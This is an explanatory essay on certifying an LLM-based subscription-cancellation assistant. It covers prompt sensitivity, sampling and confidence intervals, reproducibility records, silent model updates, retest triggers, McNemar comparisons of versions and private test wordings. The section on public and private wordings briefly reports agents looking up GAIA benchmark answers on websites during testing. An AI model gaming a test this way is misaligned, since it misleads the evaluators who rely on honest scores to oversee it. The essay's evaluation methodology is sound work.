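Their best argument is that an operator whose agent always fails on the same tasks can send those tasks to staff, but can't do this if the agent fails on different tasks each time. Accuracy can be the same in both cases. They also found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally, so a buyer can't assume that a more accurate model is more reliable.

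The comment asks for repeated runs as a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats their number mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It also asks evaluators to reword prompts systematically and report how much performance changes. Both requests are sensible, and the second would fill the gap in the current texts. But the researchers call their findings preliminary and base them on few benchmarks. Some users also don't need all four of their dimensions. The cancellation company, for example, can leave out the agent's prediction of its own failures if ordinary software checks the facts that its handovers depend on.

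### The international network's guide

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guide on 23 July. According to the guide, evaluators should always score answers the same way for every model, but they may vary the prompts. They should keep a prompt constant when testing how well it works, but look for one that suits the model when testing what the model can do, because a bad prompt reveals little about the model's abilities.

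Searching for the best prompt can inflate the result, so the International Network's guide advises splitting the test items into three sets with no overlap. Evaluators explore with two to five items, tune prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The guide calls tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also asks evaluators to record every prompt they tried, including those they discarded.

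Splitting the data makes a small tester's final score less precise. If the subscription company has 400 labelled conversations and keeps 100 for the final score, a success rate of 94% has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.7 points. With all 400, it would be about ±2.3. According to the guide, its percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the absolute size of the sets matters more. The company would do better to tune on old conversations and collect 400 new ones for the final test.

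The guide recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. It doesn't say whether the worst case should be taken across test items, repeated runs or wordings. A tester could report the worst of five runs with one prompt and believe they had followed the advice.

The guide also suggests trying several rubrics (written marking instructions) when a language model grades the answers, but it doesn't suggest trying several prompts for the model being tested. An evaluator who follows the guide closely could carefully tune one prompt, keep the final test items secret, and publish an accurate score for a wording that no customer uses. The general advice to approximate real use should prevent this, but a standard would need to rule it out explicitly.

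The guide leaves agents and the interpretation of results outside its scope, so it can't tell the company whether 94% is enough.

### What an assessor should certify

The Princeton researchers want certification to depend on demonstrated reliability. In aviation, a system must meet reliability targets before it enters service, with stricter targets for failures that do more harm. One reason to copy this is that customers can't inspect an assistant before relying on it. Another is that a target set in advance stops a company from deciding after launch that its results were good enough. The target can also depend on the role. In the researchers' example, 90% accuracy may be adequate for an agent when a person checks its work, but not when it acts alone.

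Aviation engineers calculate whether an aircraft meets the strictest safety targets from the failure rates of its components and the backups between them. They can't rely on testing alone, because showing with 95% confidence that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours would take about three billion hours without one. Nobody can yet break a language model into components and calculate from them how often it will misread "please end my plan".

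This limits the thresholds that an assessor can certify, but a test with 400 requests is easily large enough to certify a minimum of 94%. For rarer errors, the company can apply the aviation method to the software around the model. Its envelope does this by relying on customers to catch wrong proposals before they press the button. That calculation assumes that customers catch the assistant's real mistakes as reliably as they caught mistakes in the test, but a misleading explanation from the assistant could make them miss more.

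A second question is whether the certificate should name a model or a complete system. Khlaaf's case for assessing one use at a time is even stronger when answers change with wording, because the operator's instructions, the template, the parser and the customers all affect the result, and the model's developer controls none of them. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a similar approach from NIST, a draft method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives instead of using a single test for everyone.

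The objection to testing each finished service is the cost. The envelope for the cancellation assistant requires 800 sampled requests, plus at least 2,000 conversations to test 400 of them in five styles. Thousands of companies may build similar assistants on the same model, and each would pay for its own test. Buyers also need some information about a model before they build with it. Published results can help them choose a model, and companies can share test materials, but neither replaces a test of the finished service. A small company could reasonably buy a tested package, including the template and the billing connection, instead of paying to certify its own.

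Certifying the developer's procedures would be cheaper, and the certificate would last longer, because a sound procedure for testing edits to the template remains useful after hundreds of edits, any one of which can make a test result obsolete. The arrangements for such certificates are also further along. Portail Qualité's July list includes ISO/IEC 42006, a published international standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, while the frameworks for assessing AI systems themselves, ISO/IEC 42007 and the European prEN 18285, were still in preparation.

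A company can follow a bad procedure faithfully. If its manual requires staff to test each release with the standard cancellation request, an auditor will find the records in order even if the assistant fails one in five customers who write "please end my plan". A certificate for the procedure should therefore support a certificate for the system, not replace it. The procedure can give some assurance that the company will repeat the system's test when it should.

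Finally, there is a case for issuing no performance certificates yet. NIST says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". Hua and colleagues attributed much of the earlier evidence on prompt sensitivity to scoring methods, and the Princeton team had to correct the formula for one of its measures. According to the Princeton University comment, wrong answer keys in τ-bench made agents look overconfident when their answers were correct. A certificate based on such measures could mislead buyers and encourage developers to optimise for a faulty score.

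This argument is convincing against a general seal for "prompt robustness", because researchers disagree about how to measure it and nobody has defined the population of prompts it would cover. It is much weaker against a count of how many of 400 sampled customers had the right subscription cancelled. Random sampling and confidence intervals are old methods, and billing records show which subscription was cancelled. Waiting for the science to mature would also let companies keep making vaguer, untested claims.

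The best available arrangement combines parts of these positions. An assessor would certify one complete system for one use, rather than the model itself, by testing the system against minimum rates set beforehand. The assessor would also check that the company has a procedure for repeating the test.

### A certificate that the evidence could support

Suppose the company has improved the assistant since it succeeded with 86% of angry customers in testing, and an assessor now tests it against the envelope. The figures and dates in this certificate are illustrative.

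> From 9 to 20 November 2026, the assessor tested the company's cancellation assistant with the model version, effort setting, instructions (version 14), template (version 6) and tools listed in the annex. The company made no changes during the test. The results apply to typed English messages of at most 1,000 characters, sent on the company's website by logged-in customers with exactly one active subscription, as long as fewer than 10% of recent tool calls have failed. The assessor drew 400 requests to cancel and 400 other requests at random from eligible conversations of the previous three months. Testers played the customers, starting each conversation with the customer's original first message. Success required the right billing record and a correct reply, and an unnecessary handover counted as a failure. The assistant succeeded with 387 requests to cancel (96.8%; 95% Wilson interval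 94.5% to 98.1%) and 386 other requests (96.5%; 94.2% to 97.9%). Writers then put the 400 requests to cancel into five styles, and two people confirmed that each version called for the same action. The assistant succeeded with 97% of plain and polite messages, 96% of curt ones, 95% of hesitant ones and 92% of angry ones (88.9% to 94.3%). Two styles of the same request led to different outcomes in 7% of pairs, compared with 5% for two runs of identical wording. All five styles succeeded for 85% of requests. In the 800 sampled conversations, the assistant sent one false confirmation and never proposed to end a subscription that the customer wanted to keep. With 95% confidence for each, the true rates of these errors are below 0.6% and 0.4%. The results meet the minimum rates in the company's operating envelope, but they don't cover other channels, other languages or deliberate attacks. The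 certificate lapses if the company changes anything listed in the annex.

The certificate reports the random sample separately from the five styles because they support different claims. The sample represents the company's recent customers, so its intervals apply to similar requests in future. The styles show whether the assistant handles angry or hesitant requests worse than plain ones, but they depend on how a few writers imagine an angry customer. A reader who cares about real anger would need a larger sample of real complaints.

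It also reports the 7% beside the 5%, because most of the difference between styles would have occurred with the same message sent twice.

### A certificate that it could not

The company's marketing department might prefer something shorter.

> The AI model behind our assistant is certified robust to prompt variation. It understands every cancellation request, however customers phrase it, with 97% reliability, and it meets the accuracy and robustness requirements of the EU AI Act.

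The test covered an assistant with particular instructions, tools and billing software, so its results don't support claims about the underlying model. The same model could do much better or worse in a competitor's service.

A certificate could not truthfully say that the assistant succeeds with "every cancellation request, however customers phrase it," because 13 of the 400 cancellation requests in the test failed. Even if all 400 had succeeded, the assessor could have claimed with 95% confidence only that the assistant succeeds with at least 99.3% of similar requests, not all of them. The assessor could have claimed nothing about requests made by telephone or in Dutch.

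The 97% is a rounded result from the sample, but the sentence omits the population, the interval and the definition of success. A reader can't tell whether the figure applies to plain messages, all customers or the best of several templates. "Reliability" could equally mean the assistant gives the same answer 97% of the time, whether or not the answer is right.

The last claim fails for two reasons. Article 15 doesn't apply to the cancellation assistant. Even for a high-risk system, such as the one that ranks job applications, an assessor would have no harmonised standard on accuracy or robustness to test against. A certificate under EN 18286 would cover only the provider's quality management.

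## Recording the test and repeating it after changes

The certificate for the cancellation assistant lapses if the company changes anything listed in the certificate's annex. This rule works only if the annex is complete, and it doesn't cover changes that the model's provider or the customers make.

### What another tester needs

Suppose a business customer doubts the certificate and hires someone to check it. That tester needs these records from the original test.

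| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, including the operator's hidden instructions, tool descriptions and exact spacing | The tester retypes the template and leaves out a colon |
| Every wording, how writers or software produced it, and the rejected versions | Nobody can produce comparable new wordings |
| Model version, provider and dates of the runs | The same name may now refer to a different model |
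| Effort, temperature where adjustable, and maximum reply length | A new default changes the system, or a short limit cuts off replies |
| Starting state of each test account | The agent finds a subscription already cancelled |
| Scoring code and, for a model judge, its version and prompt | A different scorer gives a different success rate |
| Full logs of the conversations and the judge's verdicts | Nobody can rescore the old replies |

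The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping most of these records. It also asks evaluators to note the exact version of their code and to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without these labels, a reader could mistake a lucky trial run for the final result.

The provider matters even if the model's name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service filters content on OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own service doesn't apply that filter. The date matters too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) counts the serving date as part of the system measured, along with the model version and request settings.

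Few published results come with such records. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff to work out what an evaluation report should contain. Their software then collected results from leaderboards, evaluation tools and volunteers, matched different names for the same model, and flagged missing information. The collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

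The team grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric. Of these combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting from a minimal list needed to rerun the test. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, and the outside evaluators' reports contained 16.6% of them on average.

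Some of these settings may appear in papers that the software didn't read, so the figures could overstate how much evaluators leave out. But the minimal list is too short for a standard covering systems that are sensitive to wording. It doesn't require the prompt template, so a result could pass even if nobody knows what the model was asked. It requires the temperature, which some current models don't let users set, but doesn't require the effort level.

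Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had used the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the team's 5% threshold. When the prompts and settings are missing, a reader can't tell whether the model, the wording or the scoring caused the difference.

### Same runs, same method or same conclusion

A second tester can rerun the original prompts, apply the same method to new wordings, or check whether the original conclusion holds. Rerunning the prompts is the best way to find mistakes in the scoring or the records, but it repeats any mistake in the choice of wordings and becomes impossible once the provider withdraws the model.

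In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, then sent the identical request again. The average overlap between a model's lists ranged from 39% to 96% across the models. Sarkar then redrew the set of prompts at random many times to see whether the ranking held. The least consistent model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but each of the top two kept its place in only 68%, so the study could not support a conclusion about which model was most consistent. Within ten weeks, the provider had withdrawn four of the eight models, so nobody could rerun the study as designed.

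A usage standard should therefore require a method that another tester can apply to new wordings, and enough records to rerun the original prompts while the model is still available. It should also say in advance which results would contradict the original conclusion, because a second test can fail by chance. Suppose the assistant's true success rate on requests to cancel is 96.75%, the rate the assessor measured (387 of 400). A new test of 400 requests would need at least 386 successes for the lower end of its interval to meet the 94% minimum, and it would fall short about one time in three.

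A narrow failure in the second test is therefore weak evidence against the certificate. A result between 376 and 385 successes weakens the claim but doesn't refute it. If there are about 375 successes or fewer, the gap between the two results is hard to attribute to chance.

### Why a valid claim expires

A provider can withdraw the model or replace it under the same name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) distinguishes a moving alias, such as "gpt-4o", from a fixed version, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". Abraham and Bucknall found that the alias "deepseek-chat" had referred to ten documented releases in 19 months. A company should always request a fixed version, but only five of the nine providers Abraham and Bucknall examined documented versions that customers could fix. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model being served was the one in the published evaluation.

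The way a provider serves a model can also change. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three faults in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The software of a company using the model would have sent the same requests to the same address throughout.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) used the same prompt two weeks apart to measure how strongly xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92 and averaged 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75 and averaged 71.0, although xAI had documented no new version. Through the API, which other companies' software uses to connect to the model, the average was 24.8 both times.

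The stable API results suggest that xAI changed the website's configuration rather than the model. Elon Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no explanation. This example covers one prompt on one service, but it shows why an API test can't support a lasting claim about a website.

Models accessed through an API can change as well. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, used the same API name to test the model behind the ChatGPT-5 chat service twice, two months apart, in conversations about delusions and conspiracy theories. The model's behaviour reversed between the tests. This is weaker evidence than the Grok case because a second model played the user, so only the opening messages were fixed. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) gave GPT models identical prediction tasks over 18 months, and one model's error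 shifted sharply within a day when OpenAI changed the endpoint.

A model used as a judge can change too. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the judge's agreement with human essay marks rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A tester who updates the judge and the assistant together can't tell which update changed the score.

Finally, customers' phrasing can change, as it would if the company renamed its subscriptions "plans", and last year's sample would no longer represent them.

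### Monitoring between tests

There is little settled guidance on how to notice such changes. Drawing on three workshops and 87 papers, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4) that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still at an early stage. Workshop participants wanted performance baselines, and thresholds for how far a system may deviate before someone reviews it. They also asked how often to re-evaluate a system, what should trigger a re-evaluation, and how to document changes in users' behaviour. The report does not answer these questions, so a company has to write its own rule.

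One obstacle Rao's team describes is having no correct answers to compare live results with. The subscription company is better off than most because its billing records show what the assistant did. They don't show what the customer wanted, so employees should also read a random sample of conversations, perhaps 100 a month. Customer surveys are a poor substitute. One workshop participant warned that mainly unhappy people answer them.

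The company can detect some silent changes by rerunning a fixed set of conversations. In the illustrative certificate, 5% of paired runs with identical wording had different outcomes. If the company reruns 200 stored conversations every week, about ten should differ from the reference run by chance. Twenty or more would differ by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks, so the company should investigate when that many do.

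### A retest rule for the cancellation assistant

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger for providers: a large change in capability, a drift in behaviour, and a change to a component such as the system prompt or content filter. The subscription company can adapt these, and the component trigger is the easiest to apply to its own edits because nobody has to measure anything first. It needs the weekly check to catch changes the provider doesn't disclose.

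| Trigger | Test required |
|---|---|
| New model version, provider or effort setting | Full |
| New tool or permitted action | Full |
| Any edit to the instructions, template or billing connection | Partial |
| Twenty or more changed outcomes in the weekly check | Partial |
| New product names, or a visible shift in how customers write | New random sample of 400 requests to cancel and 400 others |
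| Monthly reading suggests that success has fallen below a minimum | Full |
| Twelve months since the last full test | Full |

A full retest uses a new random sample of 800 requests, the five styles, and attempts at every forbidden action. A partial retest compares the new version with the certified one on the stored requests and styles, and repeats the attempts at forbidden actions. If the new version performs worse, the company must reverse the change or run a full retest.

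The company should always compare a changed version with the certified version. Ten edits that each lower the success rate by half a point could all pass a comparison with the previous version, yet together lower the rate by 5 points. If the provider has withdrawn the certified version, the company can only use its stored results, which is one more reason to run a full test.

Under the envelope, the promise does not hold after an edit until the company has tested it, so the old version should stay in service during the test. Chishti and colleagues describe this as a gate that blocks an update until it meets written requirements. They also recommend a separate score for each kind of risk. In their small trial with Claude models, results on tasks that required JSON changed considerably between versions, while results for database and login code stayed stable. An average over all the tasks could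 have hidden the JSON failures.

### Comparing versions on the same requests

Suppose the certified assistant succeeds in 773 of the 800 sampled conversations and an edited version succeeds in 762. If the versions are equally good and we treat the results as two unrelated samples, the chance of a drop at least this large is about 8%. Most testers would not call that drop significant.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show why this method misses real declines. Both versions face the same items, so items on which they agree say nothing about which is better. The researchers use an exact one-sided version of McNemar's test, which looks only at the items that flipped. If the versions are equally good, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. With L losses and G gains, the chance of at least L losses among the L + G flips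 is

p = Σ_{k=L}^{L+G} C(L + G, k) / 2^(L+G),

where C(L + G, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from L + G.

If 20 conversations got worse and nine got better, p is about 3%, so the same results that looked inconclusive are now fairly good evidence of a decline. In one of Kübler and colleagues' tests, compressing parts of Llama 3.1 8B's calculations lowered accuracy by only 0.79%, but p was about 0.00002. Their method can detect drops as small as 0.3% when there are enough items.

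Random variation adds flips in both directions, so it makes a decline harder to detect but doesn't favour either version. Versions of one request in the five styles aren't independent items, so the company should test each style separately. It should also expect about one false alarm a year if it makes 20 harmless edits and uses a 5% threshold.

A pass means only that the test detected no clear decline, and with very few flips it could miss a serious one. The new version must also meet the minimum rates, and here it doesn't. If its 762 successes divide evenly between requests to cancel and other requests, each group has 381 out of 400, and the lower end of the interval is 92.7%, below the required 94%.

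A success score can also miss a change in policy. *RADE* (2026) suggests counting how many requests lead to a different type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a handover. The changes show which conversations to read, though a change isn't necessarily bad. This count misses a wrong end date in an otherwise normal confirmation, so the company needs the success score as well.

### A public method with private wordings

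Publishing the test wordings lets outsiders check that they are fair and rerun them. But it also lets developers train models on them, and a high score may then show only that the model has learned the test. Agents can look up answers during a test, too. Researchers at Princeton University found many cases of agents going straight to websites with copies of the GAIA benchmark to find the answers, and have since blocked common sources.

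If the assessor keeps everything secret, nobody outside can tell whether they chose easy wordings or marked valid replies as failures. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and keep the current wordings private. The published method would include the population of requests, the sampling rule, the instructions to the writers, the checks on meaning and the scoring code. Before the test, the assessor can publish a digital fingerprint of the private file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a wording. After retiring the wordings, the assessor can publish them with personal details removed, and anyone can compare them with the fingerprint.

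Abraham and Bucknall similarly suggest rotating test sets or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones. They expect this to reduce the problem of developers optimising for the test, but not eliminate it.

The test of the cancellation assistant has a further weakness, because the assessor samples requests from the company's chat records, which the company may have used to train or adjust the assistant. The company should give the assessor a list of all conversations used in development so that the assessor can exclude them. Better still, the assessor can sample conversations that took place after the company finalised the version under test.

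The model's provider also receives the private wordings when the test runs. The company should therefore use a service whose terms forbid training on its data, and replace the wordings regularly. The assessor can check for leaks by testing retired, published wordings alongside new private ones from the same population. If the assistant succeeds on 98% of the published requests and 91% of the private ones, the certificate should report 91%.
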